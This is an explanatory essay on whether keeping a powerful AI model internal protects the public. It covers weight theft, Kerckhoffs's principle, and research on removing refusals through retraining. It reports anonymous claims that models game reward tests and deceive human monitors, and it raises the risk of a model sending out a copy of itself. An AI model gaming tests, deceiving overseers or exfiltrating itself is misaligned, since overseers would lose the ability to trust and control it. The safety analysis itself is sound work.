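# Can a capable AI model be kept safe by not releasing it?

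## What does it mean to keep a model internal, and what is the objection?

Internal deployment means that a company uses an AI model it trained but gives no outside customers access. Most commercial models start this way, because staff test and use a model before the company sells access. A developer may also keep a model internal as a policy because it judges the model too dangerous for the public, and rely on restricted access to keep everyone else safe.

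That policy came into open dispute in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that more than two dozen sources see a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources described a debate over whether Anthropic and OpenAI should keep future models for internal use only, and whether they should go on training new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. No reason for this was reported. One possible reason is that the policy depends on a secret, and secrets of this kind eventually get out. Parts of this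 objection come from AI evaluators, security engineers and essayists, most of whom were writing about something slightly different.

### Weights and training

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The weights are stored as a computer file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original.

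The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two phases in which developers set the weights. In the first, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably do what people ask. It may respond to a question with more questions like it.

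Developers next train the model to follow instructions, as part of what they call post-training. They first train the base model on demonstrations, such as requests paired with good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's outputs and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind of output that raters like. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answers can replace the ratings. This phase needs much less computing than pre-training.

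A model's readiness to follow instructions and any habit of refusing harmful ones are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Someone with a copy of those weights can alter both with a little more training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists users' ability to undo the developer's safety training among the known weaknesses of models that anyone may download.

### Intent-aligned, value-aligned and helpful-only models

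An intent-aligned model tries to do what its operator wants, while a value-aligned model acts on ethical aims of its own and refuses instructions that violate them. If an engineer told each model to break into a hospital's network and meant it, the intent-aligned model would try, and the value-aligned model would refuse no matter who asked.

Both terms concern what a model is trying to do, not how well it does it. An intent-aligned model can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect.

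Developers train a helpful-only model to carry out requests without training it to refuse harmful ones. The term describes the model's training, not its aims. Such a model may comply with every request in testing and still have picked up an aim that nobody intended, in which case it is not intent-aligned. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that companies experiment with helpful-only models in their own research but do not offer them to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave to selected partners but withheld from general sale, mentions a helpful-only version without any safeguards, which Anthropic used in some of its risk evaluations.

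Models on public sale usually follow most instructions and refuse some. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, an online essay, argues that in practice developers mainly aim for instruction-following. That is one writer's judgement, and Anthropic describes its own aim differently, as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written "constitution". Still, developers have a reason to lean towards intent alignment. If training gives a model the wrong ethical aims and the model sticks to them against its developers' wishes, they may have no easy way to correct it.

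### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed extreme, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists. For the question of safety, four steps are enough:

| Step | Who can run the model | Who can inspect the weights | Who can retrain the model |
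|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | Staff with access to the weights | The developer |
| Limited release | The developer, and chosen outside organisations through the developer's servers | Staff with access to the weights | The developer, and partners if it offers them a retraining service |
| General release through servers | Any customer who accepts the terms | Staff with access to the weights | The developer, and customers if it offers them a retraining service |
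| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | Anyone |

While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can watch what users do, block requests, fix faults and withdraw access. This control is imperfect, and Solaiman points out that approved users can share their passwords or screens with unapproved people. Outsiders can also collect a model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, transfers part of the capability without access to the weights. Purely internal use gives outsiders no answers to collect, and giving even a few partners access weakens this protection.

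Releasing a model's weights openly is a much bigger step than the others, because nobody can reverse it. Hosting sites can take a model down, but they can't delete the copies people have already saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to an open release, except that a thief may have the most capable model available and none of the developer's legal or commercial reasons for caution. A theft can therefore move a model from the top row of the table nearly to the bottom in an afternoon, at least for the thief and anyone the thief shares it with.

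### The plan and the objection

The plan to keep people safe by keeping a model internal comes down to a short argument:

1. The model does what its operators want.
2. Its operators are trustworthy.
3. Nobody else can operate it.
4. Therefore the model is safe.

"Safe" here must mean that the model does no serious harm to people outside the company. Each premise rules out one source of such harm. If the model does what its operators want, it will not pursue harmful aims of its own. If the operators are trustworthy, they will not order harm. If nobody else can operate the model, no outsider can order harm either. Even if all three premises hold, an obedient model can misunderstand a well-meant order and cause harm by accident, so the argument can at most rule out deliberate harm. The premise that the operators are trustworthy is also stronger than it seems, because it must hold for every employee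 with access, not just the company's leaders.

The objection is to premise 3. Outsiders cannot operate the model because they do not have the weights and do not know how to produce equivalent ones. Both the weights and that knowledge are information, which can spread. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights, an employee may leak them, or the model itself may send out a copy. Another developer may also reach the same capability without stealing anything. A company can perhaps prevent each of these for some time, but the objector claims that it cannot prevent all of them forever.

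This is more than an ordinary worry about theft because the rest of the plan gives no protection once premise 3 has failed. However trustworthy the company's staff are, they have no control over what somebody else does with a copy. The model's obedience, a safety feature inside the company, becomes useful to the new holder, who can train away any loyalty or reluctance that gets in the way. The developer also has no way to recall the copy.

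Security through obscurity means relying mainly on an attacker not knowing how a system works, where it is or that it exists. Security engineers contrast it with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key that can be changed. Some critics of secret AI development accept that secrecy offers some protection, but dispute how much a safety plan should rely on it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a short paper from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives "some degree of security through obscurity".

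The secret also has to be kept from adversaries, not only from the public. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), points out that the Manhattan Project was hidden from the United States Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The essay predicts that the Chinese government would likewise learn of a secret American project. This is only one precedent, and learning that a project exists is much less than obtaining its weights. But it shows that a project can stay hidden from the public and still be discovered by the adversary it was meant to be hidden from.

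Premises 1 and 2 can also fail, and then guarding the weights well makes little difference. METR names three dangers that exist before any release: thieves may take the model (premise 3), employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons (premise 2), and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended (premise 1). METR was arguing against safety policies that focus on testing just before public release. Such tests suit a car or a medical device, where the main danger is to the customer, but METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which needs strict laboratory security long before anyone uses it.

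There is some reason to doubt premise 1 in particular. Instruction training rewards outputs that raters like, but a model can produce such outputs without trying to do what people want. One well-known result is a model that flatters its users. The worries in the Axios report, as Daily Sabah summarises them, are also mostly about models that seek approval or reward in unintended ways. Employees said that models learn to game the tests that earn them rewards, and that the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. These accounts are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check them. If they are right, the problem starts inside the company, even if the weights never leave it.

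### Why developers hold models back

A company may keep a model internal because it fears that criminals or hostile states would use it to attack computer systems or make weapons. It may also hold the model back until safety work is finished. Stix and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

Companies may also keep a model internal for competitive reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose model can do the work of AI researchers may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling access, and that keeping it off the market also keeps it from rivals. They offer this mainly as a forecast and say there is little public evidence on internal use. Serving a large model to many customers also takes chips that the developer could use for research. For an established model, though, cost usually favours release.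 The same study cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run, which gives the developer a strong incentive to find customers.

The plan covers cases where a developer withholds a model to protect people, because the model could be misused or because safety work on it is unfinished. A developer that withholds a model for competitive reasons may look the same from outside, but it has not argued that this makes anyone safer, and it has a strong incentive to use the model as intensively as it can. Stix and colleagues suspect that safeguards inside a company will tend to be weaker than those on public products, partly because safeguards often make a model less capable and partly because there are no customers to demand them.

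### Safe for now, or safe indefinitely

People who defend withholding a model may be making either of two claims, and the objection bears on them very differently.

The modest claim is that withholding is safe for now. It needs premise 3 to hold for months or perhaps a few years, and people who make it usually say what will be done in the meantime. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms between stages. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, likewise reported that Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview was to give the software industry time to prepare. Someone who holds this view can accept that the secret will get out one day, as long as they think it will last long enough.

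The stronger claim is that withholding is safe indefinitely, but small yearly risks add up. If a developer has the same chance *p* of losing control of the weights each year, its chance of keeping them for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is 95% for one year, about 60% for ten and about 36% for twenty. In practice, better security would lower the yearly risk and more determined attackers would raise it, but for the claim to hold over the long run, the risk would have to keep falling towards zero. Even then, withholding the model would not stop another developer from building an equivalent one.

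METR observes that a company can end the risks of internal use by no longer using a model, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company stores the weights.

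## Is withholding a model security through obscurity?

Computer security engineers use "security through obscurity" as a criticism. Whether a developer that withholds a model deserves it depends on which secret the developer is relying on, because engineers willingly rely on some kinds of secret and expect others to become known eventually. The developer keeps secret the model's weights, its knowledge of how to train such a model, the places and accounts through which staff reach the model, and sometimes the fact that the model exists.

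### Kerckhoffs's principle

The distinction goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris and had a strong interest in ciphers. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which may be an agreed word or number, can easily read it. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883), he set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in war. The last three concern convenience: the cipher has to work over the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The first three concern secrecy, and Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, give them in English roughly as follows:

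1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not demand secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.

The second requirement is what engineers now call Kerckhoffs's principle. By secrecy he meant secrecy about the apparatus, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key still had to stay secret. He worried that the enemy would capture the apparatus, much more than that someone would betray it. An army has to give its cipher system to many people, and the enemy could capture it in any engagement that one of them takes part in. If the system works only while the enemy doesn't know it, the army can then no longer rely on it. He condemned the French army's code dictionary for this reason alone. He also rejected a device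 by an Austrian colonel, Fleissner, a metal plate with holes that the writer turns on the page to scatter the letters of a message. Kerckhoffs thought that the device seemed unbreakable and that users could vary it endlessly, but he considered it unfit for war because it depended on secrecy.

Some authorities disagreed with Kerckhoffs. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher only has to hold for that long, and that an army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, stay sensitive for much longer. Once the enemy has worked out a key, he can immediately read every further message that uses it. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential but deceptive, because no army could count on doing so throughout a long campaign. The dispute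 resembles the one about withholding AI models. A secret needs less protection if it only has to last until something else is ready than if it has to last permanently.

In its modern form, the principle requires only that designers build the system as if the enemy already knew how it worked. They can do this without publishing anything.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He treated a cipher system as a family of ways to scramble a message, with the key picking out one of them, and assumed that the enemy knows the family but not the key. He expected readers to call this unrealistic, since a codebreaker often doesn't know which system the other side is using, and he gave two answers to that objection.

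His first answer was that a hidden choice of system can count as part of the key. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If the codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used, and each type has this many keys, the number of possibilities triples. In bits, each of which doubles the number of possibilities, the key accounts for about 88 and the hidden choice of cipher for fewer than two. So a hidden design adds some security, but very little compared with a good key.

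Shannon's second answer was that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably learn the system eventually. He thought this held even for an entirely new system that the enemy could not anticipate.

### Obscurity as a layer and as the main defence

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, asked what AI researchers can learn from this history. They call the idea that hiding helps "in a technical sense *correct*". If a company builds in the best protections available and also keeps quiet about how the system works, attackers may well have a harder time, because they first have to figure the system out.

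Critics of security through obscurity object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. A company that does so may feel safer than it is, because attackers can find a system's flaws even if nobody has published them. The critics add that closed systems tend to become less robust over time, partly because outsiders can't find and report faults.

One way to tell whether secrecy is a main defence or only one layer is to ask what would still protect people if the secret got out. If the design of a well-built cipher machine leaks, the key still protects the messages. Almost nothing would protect people if the weights of an obedient, internal company model leaked, because whoever had them could run the model and retrain it. By this measure, a developer that counts on not releasing a model is using secrecy as its main defence.

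That doesn't by itself make the policy a mistake. Every cipher relies completely on the secrecy of its key, and Kerckhoffs saw nothing wrong with that. He objected to relying on secrets that many people have to share and that nobody can replace. So the criticism has to be about the kind of secret a developer is keeping. The paper by Hall and colleagues helps only indirectly with this question, because it is about transparency about AI systems, not the protection of weights. They also say explicitly that their principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail.

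### Four secrets

A developer with an unreleased model may be keeping all of these:

| Secret | What an outsider can do with it | What the developer can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run and retrain the model, given suitable hardware | Nothing that disables the copy |
| Algorithmic insights (how to train such a model well) | Train a comparable model, given chips, data and time | Find better methods, while the old ones go on working for others |
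| Location and access routes | Aim an attack at the right buildings, machines or accounts | Change passwords and encryption keys quickly, and move machines slowly |
| The model's existence or abilities | Decide that theft or a rival project is worth the effort | Almost nothing |

Algorithmic insights are the clearest case of a hidden design. They are in code, documents and researchers' heads, much as the French army's system was in its officers' baggage. Kerckhoffs's argument applies almost unchanged, since the secret can spread without a traitor as researchers change jobs and talk to colleagues. A company also can't make a leaked insight worthless by replacing it, as it could with a key.

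A leaked insight does less immediate damage than leaked weights, however, because the recipient still has to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that published research most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. For the training methods of the most advanced models, that zone probably contains other AI companies and well-funded states, but few ordinary criminals.

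Information about where a model is stored and how to reach it includes both keys, in Kerckhoffs's sense, and parts of the design. Passwords and the encryption keys for stored files are keys, and a company can replace them in minutes. The layout of a network and the address of a data centre are parts of the design, though it's still sensible to keep them secret. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's example of an army, which doesn't publish the position of its land mines because it has little to learn from outsiders about them. But the protection should still hold when an attacker has the address.

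Secrets about weak points in software may also be getting shorter-lived. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a recent case in which a researcher found a serious flaw in Linux, an operating system that many servers run on. Following the usual practice, he posted the repair openly and told only a closed list of engineers how serious the flaw was. Somebody else noticed the repair, understood what it meant and made the flaw public. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after the first report.

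Kaufman blames the growing number of groups that use AI to scan software. He doesn't show that AI found this flaw, and it is a single case. He also gave the repair to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security fix. When he included the accompanying description, all three identified it as one. When he gave them only the changed lines, one answered that it certainly was, one that it probably was and one that it was unlikely to be. He ran each test once and warns readers not to make much of the results. Still, a company with an undiscovered flaw in its servers should probably expect others to be looking for it too.

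The existence of a model is another kind of secret. Shannon used the term concealment systems for methods, such as invisible ink, that hide from the enemy the fact that there is a message. He left them out of his theory and called them "primarily a psychological problem". Hiding a model similarly works while nobody thinks to look for it, and once somebody does, there is no mathematical way to calculate how much protection is left.

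METR concedes that secrecy gives some security through obscurity, but only when the secret is a model's existence or capabilities. The concession is in a footnote to a passage where METR asks companies to be more open. METR accepts that a developer need not announce every dangerous ability immediately, just as a researcher who finds a software flaw doesn't publish it the same day. But it also thinks that hiding abilities harms the public. Its example is an image generator that can produce realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a tool exists may be fooled by a suspicious photograph that they could otherwise have distrusted.

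Keeping a model's existence secret can make thieves less likely to try to steal it, but it doesn't help much against a state that already assumes every leading company has an unreleased model stronger than the one it sells.

### Are the weights like a key?

Withholding a model depends most on keeping its weights secret. In one respect the weights resemble a strong cryptographic key, because a large model has many billions of them and nobody could guess them all.

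Codebreakers usually find keys by studying patterns in the encrypted text, rather than by trying every key. A substitution cipher has far more keys than anyone could test by hand, yet Shannon estimated that about 50 letters of encrypted English are usually enough to leave only one plausible reading. Distillation similarly uses the outputs of a publicly sold model to train another model to imitate it. A purely internal model gives outsiders no outputs to work from, so in this respect it is better protected than a cipher whose messages are sent by radio.

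The claim that nobody can guess the weights has a second problem. In an ordinary cipher, a codebreaker has to recover the sender's key or something equivalent to it. Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't need that model's weights, because a separate training run may produce different weights that do the same work. The size of the file makes the weights hard to guess, but it doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model.

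Comparing model weights to a secret key works less well after a theft. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who quote Kerckhoffs's principle often forget the adjacent requirement that users be able to change the key. An army can recover from a theft by issuing a new key, because the stolen one won't open any message sent afterwards. Kerckhoffs had only limited confidence in key changes during a real war. A developer whose weights have been stolen can change every password in the company and train a new model, but the stolen copy will still work as before.

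A developer must also expose the weights to use them. It can encrypt the file in storage, but the system must decrypt the weights before the chips can calculate with them. A cipher key must also be readable in use, but it is short enough for one small device to store it and do the calculation without the key ever leaving the device. A large model, by contrast, runs across many chips at once, in machines that need maintenance, repairs and software updates. Special hardware that keeps data encrypted until it is inside the processor can narrow this gap in protection.

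Sellers of films and music have a related problem, because a customer's player must decode a film to show it. Hall and colleagues list copy protection for such media among the areas where obscurity is still common.

The biggest difference between stealing a key and stealing a model's weights is what the thief gets. A key is valuable because of the messages it opens, and there may be few of those if the army notices the loss quickly. The weights are valuable in themselves, because one copy contains everything the training produced, including abilities the developer may not have discovered yet. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights are more like the message that the cipher and key protect than like the key.

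### How much of the charge is left

If the weights are the asset being protected, Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the system that protects them. A developer can assume that an attacker knows which data centre holds the weights, what software runs there and what the security procedures are, and rely on encryption keys and login credentials that it can replace. Engineers call this confidentiality, and a hospital does the same with patient records. It isn't security through obscurity, though that term does fit a company that mainly hopes nobody will find the server.

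The objector also can't rely on Shannon's prediction alone. Shannon said that an enemy will eventually discover the *system*. He didn't say the same of keys, and his theory would be of little practical use if enemies always discovered keys too. His prediction supports the claim that rivals will eventually learn how a developer trains its models, but to show that someone will steal a particular file, the objector needs evidence about thieves and defences.

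The engineers' worry about recovery does carry over to AI models. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that could fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience", and a model's weights can't. The computer security field has had losses of this kind. Companies and public bodies used to publish datasets about individuals with the names removed, believing that nobody could tell whose records they were. Hall and colleagues recount how researchers then identified people in data from the internet company AOL, from Netflix and from population registers. Organisations became more careful about what they published, but, as the paper notes, they couldn't undo the earlier publications.

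METR calls training a model "much less reversible" than using or releasing it, because a trained model can be stolen even if the company never runs it again. The company could remove that risk by deleting every copy, but only if none has already been stolen, and it may not find out about a theft for some time.

Treating model weights like any other confidential data is less safe than it sounds. A bank can cancel cards whose numbers are stolen, but a developer has no comparable remedy for stolen weights, so its protections have to be much better than a bank's to leave the public equally safe. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system partly because a pessimistic assumption is a safe one. The same reasoning would favour planning for a theft even if nobody could show that one was likely.

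Hall and colleagues list further differences between AI and the systems that security engineers are used to, and one of them also weakens the comparison with a key. In ordinary software, a designer can usually separate how the system works from the private data that people put into it, and can publish the first while protecting the second. A trained model mixes the two, because its behaviour comes from its training data and parts of that data may be recoverable from the weights. A developer therefore can't cleanly divide the model into a public design and a secret key.

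Hall and colleagues also point out that publishing the measures a developer trains or tests its model against can make them easier to game, and they know of no good parallel for this in security research. Some secrecy then helps the system work, which is the reverse of what a follower of Kerckhoffs would expect. Finally, security engineers formed their habits in a field where almost any single failure is survivable. Hall and colleagues note that some people oppose the wide release of AI tools because they fear a threat to human existence, and that this fear has no counterpart in security.

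### When disclosure doesn't lead to a fix

The slogan entered the AI debate through arguments about publication. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also borrowed from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team's reasons for publishing it were that bad actors could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders need to know the attack, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated GPT-2 and published the result, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay in disclosing software flaws, which is often about one month.

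Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments make sense for software but may not for AI. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, so disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. When a flaw can't be fixed so easily, disclosure can help attackers more.

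One of their examples is the master key system used in many hotels and office buildings, where a single key can open many locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how somebody with an ordinary key to one door could work out the shape of the master key. He said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up the master key system. Publishing the method therefore told both building owners and burglars about a problem that was expensive to fix. Publishing research on dangerous viruses can be worse, because scientists have not managed to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV.

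Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, makes the comparison with biology in an earlier post, *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023), which Hall and colleagues also cite. Computer security researchers routinely try to break new systems and publish how they did it after perhaps 90 days. Kaufman thinks this has been tremendously good for software but would be bad for biosecurity. Software companies can repair their own products, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. "With biology there is no vendor," he writes. A specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible. So people in his part of the field discourage each other from looking for new ways to cause harm, and keep quiet about any they find.

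A dangerous AI model seems closer to the virus than to the software flaw, at least when people can't quickly defend against the harm. If the model is good at finding holes in software, publishing its weights might help defenders repair them, although attackers would have the same tool on the same day. If it can help somebody design a pathogen, there may be no repair to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded in 2020 that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They were writing about published research and models far less capable than today's, but greater capability doesn't obviously weaken their argument.

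This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Kerckhoffs's principle obliges a developer to release its models. It doesn't answer the objection that the secret may not last. A leak would do irreparable damage, which is a reason to keep the secret but doesn't affect whether it will last.

To explain why biologists are so cautious, Kaufman asks readers to imagine a world in which computer security never developed as a field. Cars and surgical robots run on old, badly protected software that nobody remembers how to repair. Anyone who made a serious effort could cause immense destruction, and the only reason this doesn't happen is that the people with the skill have better things to do. In that world, publishing flaws would be reckless and Kaufman's advice to keep quiet is sound, but the people in those cars would still be depending on nobody making the effort.

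## If the model is stolen, whose goals does it follow?

An intent-aligned model follows the goals of whoever operates it, so a stolen one follows the thief's. Nothing in the weights establishes who owns them. When the developer's staff use the model, it learns who they are and what they want from the text of their request and the standing instructions that the developer's software puts before each conversation. A thief writes both, so the thief can claim to be the developer, and the model has no independent way to check.

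Better intent alignment makes a stolen model more useful to the thief, because a model with aims of its own might fail its new operator as easily as its old one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind. Misuse is when a person tells an AI system to do harm that its developer never intended, and misalignment is when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. Someone who steals a perfectly intent-aligned model can misuse it without any misalignment, so progress on misalignment gives no protection against such misuse.

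### Safeguards outside and inside the weights

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't watch how the copy is used, block requests to it or withdraw access. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring, in which separate programs estimate how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. Some of these programs examine the model's internal calculations as well as its words, and staff may also check the outputs. This monitoring depends on the developer's own software and staff, so it doesn't cover a copy that a thief runs on other machines.

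A stolen copy of a model keeps two kinds of safeguard. The first is its training to refuse harmful requests. The second is a lack of dangerous knowledge, since the model can't explain something it never learned, even if it no longer refuses. Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place, so it works only if further training doesn't remove it.

A developer that sells retraining as a service can inspect customers' data, or repair a model's safeguards after a customer has damaged them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, point out that these defences need central control over the retraining. The developer has no such control over stolen weights, so it can rely only on protections it built into the model before the theft.

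An internal model may have little of this protection. If staff use a helpful-only version, it has no trained refusals for a thief to remove.

### What a thief needs to run the model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations. A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up 1 terabyte (TB) if each weight is one byte. A server with eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each has 1.13 TB of memory, so the weights fit, but only 0.13 TB is left for the conversation in progress and intermediate results. Two such servers run the model comfortably.

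The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about this big. vLLM is a free program for running AI models, and its *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 accelerators as the smallest set-up on an older chip with less memory. The guide also reports tests on two servers with 16 accelerators of the 141-gigabyte type between them. In one test, they handled 16 requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output, in about a minute. That is enough for a small team of hackers, but far too little to run the model on the scale its developer can, because the thief doesn't have the developer's chips.

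Engineers can shrink the file by storing most weights in about half a byte each, with some loss of precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* describes running the model in this format on a single server with eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* lists a set-up for the later Kimi K2.6 with four of the company's newer chips.

Models are growing, but so is the memory in each chip. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56 TB file. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran it on one server with eight of its own accelerators, and estimated that the weights and a text of a million tokens would fill about 71% of the server's memory. AMD made no claims about speed. A thief could also rent the hardware. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) quotes a cheap "spot" rate of $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day,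 for 32 older accelerators running this model.

These figures probably make running a stolen model look slightly easier than it would be. Moonshot AI published its models so that people could run them, and chip makers and volunteers wrote the software to do it. A thief might first have to steal or rebuild the code that runs the model, and a company renting out computers might notice a large, unfamiliar model on them. Neither problem would delay a state with its own data centres and engineers for long.

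### How well refusals survive retraining

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seventeen people spent one to three hours posing as bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. They told participants to make their pretended intentions obvious and to question two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the technology company Meta. One version kept the refusals Meta had trained into it. Other developers had retrained the second to answer anything for about $200, whereas the original training of Llama 2 had taken several million dollars' worth of computing.

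The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information they would have needed, though one came very close. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it didn't measure how much the model added. It is better evidence of how cheaply refusals can be removed. Gopal and colleagues concluded that future models with released weights would spread the means to make biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded", but they had tested only one safeguard, refusals, in one model.

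Refusals were still easy to remove in 2026. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had specially hardened, against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of retraining. For each combination of model and method, an automatic search tried 40 settings. The team kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. They then graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

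These models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter, which is some reason to expect the same of larger ones. Even harmless retraining weakened refusals, so a thief might weaken them without trying to.

The same team then applied seven published hardening methods to three models. None withstood the full attacks. Some of the methods weakened the model more than they hindered the attacker. One of the ready-made hardened models had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with roughly 0.45 for the ordinary version.

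Hardening worked better when the attack was deliberately weak, with at most 64 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and only 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That may help against a casual user who downloads a model, but anyone able to steal one from a leading AI company is unlikely to stop at 64 steps.

Readers also have reason to be wary of published claims in this field. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review that found researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other people test the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps.

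### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering out biology documents that could help somebody make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents. In some versions, a small AI model then rechecked some of these and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

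The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, and that resistance lasted more than ten times as long as it did with the best methods that developers apply after training. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

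The computing needed is still not a high barrier for a thief. Each attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think a thief would be short of good training material instead. The creators of the datasets and tests they used reported spending more than $200,000, and really dangerous material might need rarer expertise. That cost would stop many criminals but would hardly stop a government.

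Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of increasing size, up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and this gap widened with each increase in scale. Filtering whole documents produced a gap of only about 30 times. The token-filtered models were also ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models treated after training with a leading method for erasing knowledge.

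Rathi and Radford's largest model was more than 500 times smaller than the trillion-weight example above, so the trend may not hold at that size. They chose medicine partly because they couldn't afford to train models big enough to have the actual dangerous abilities.

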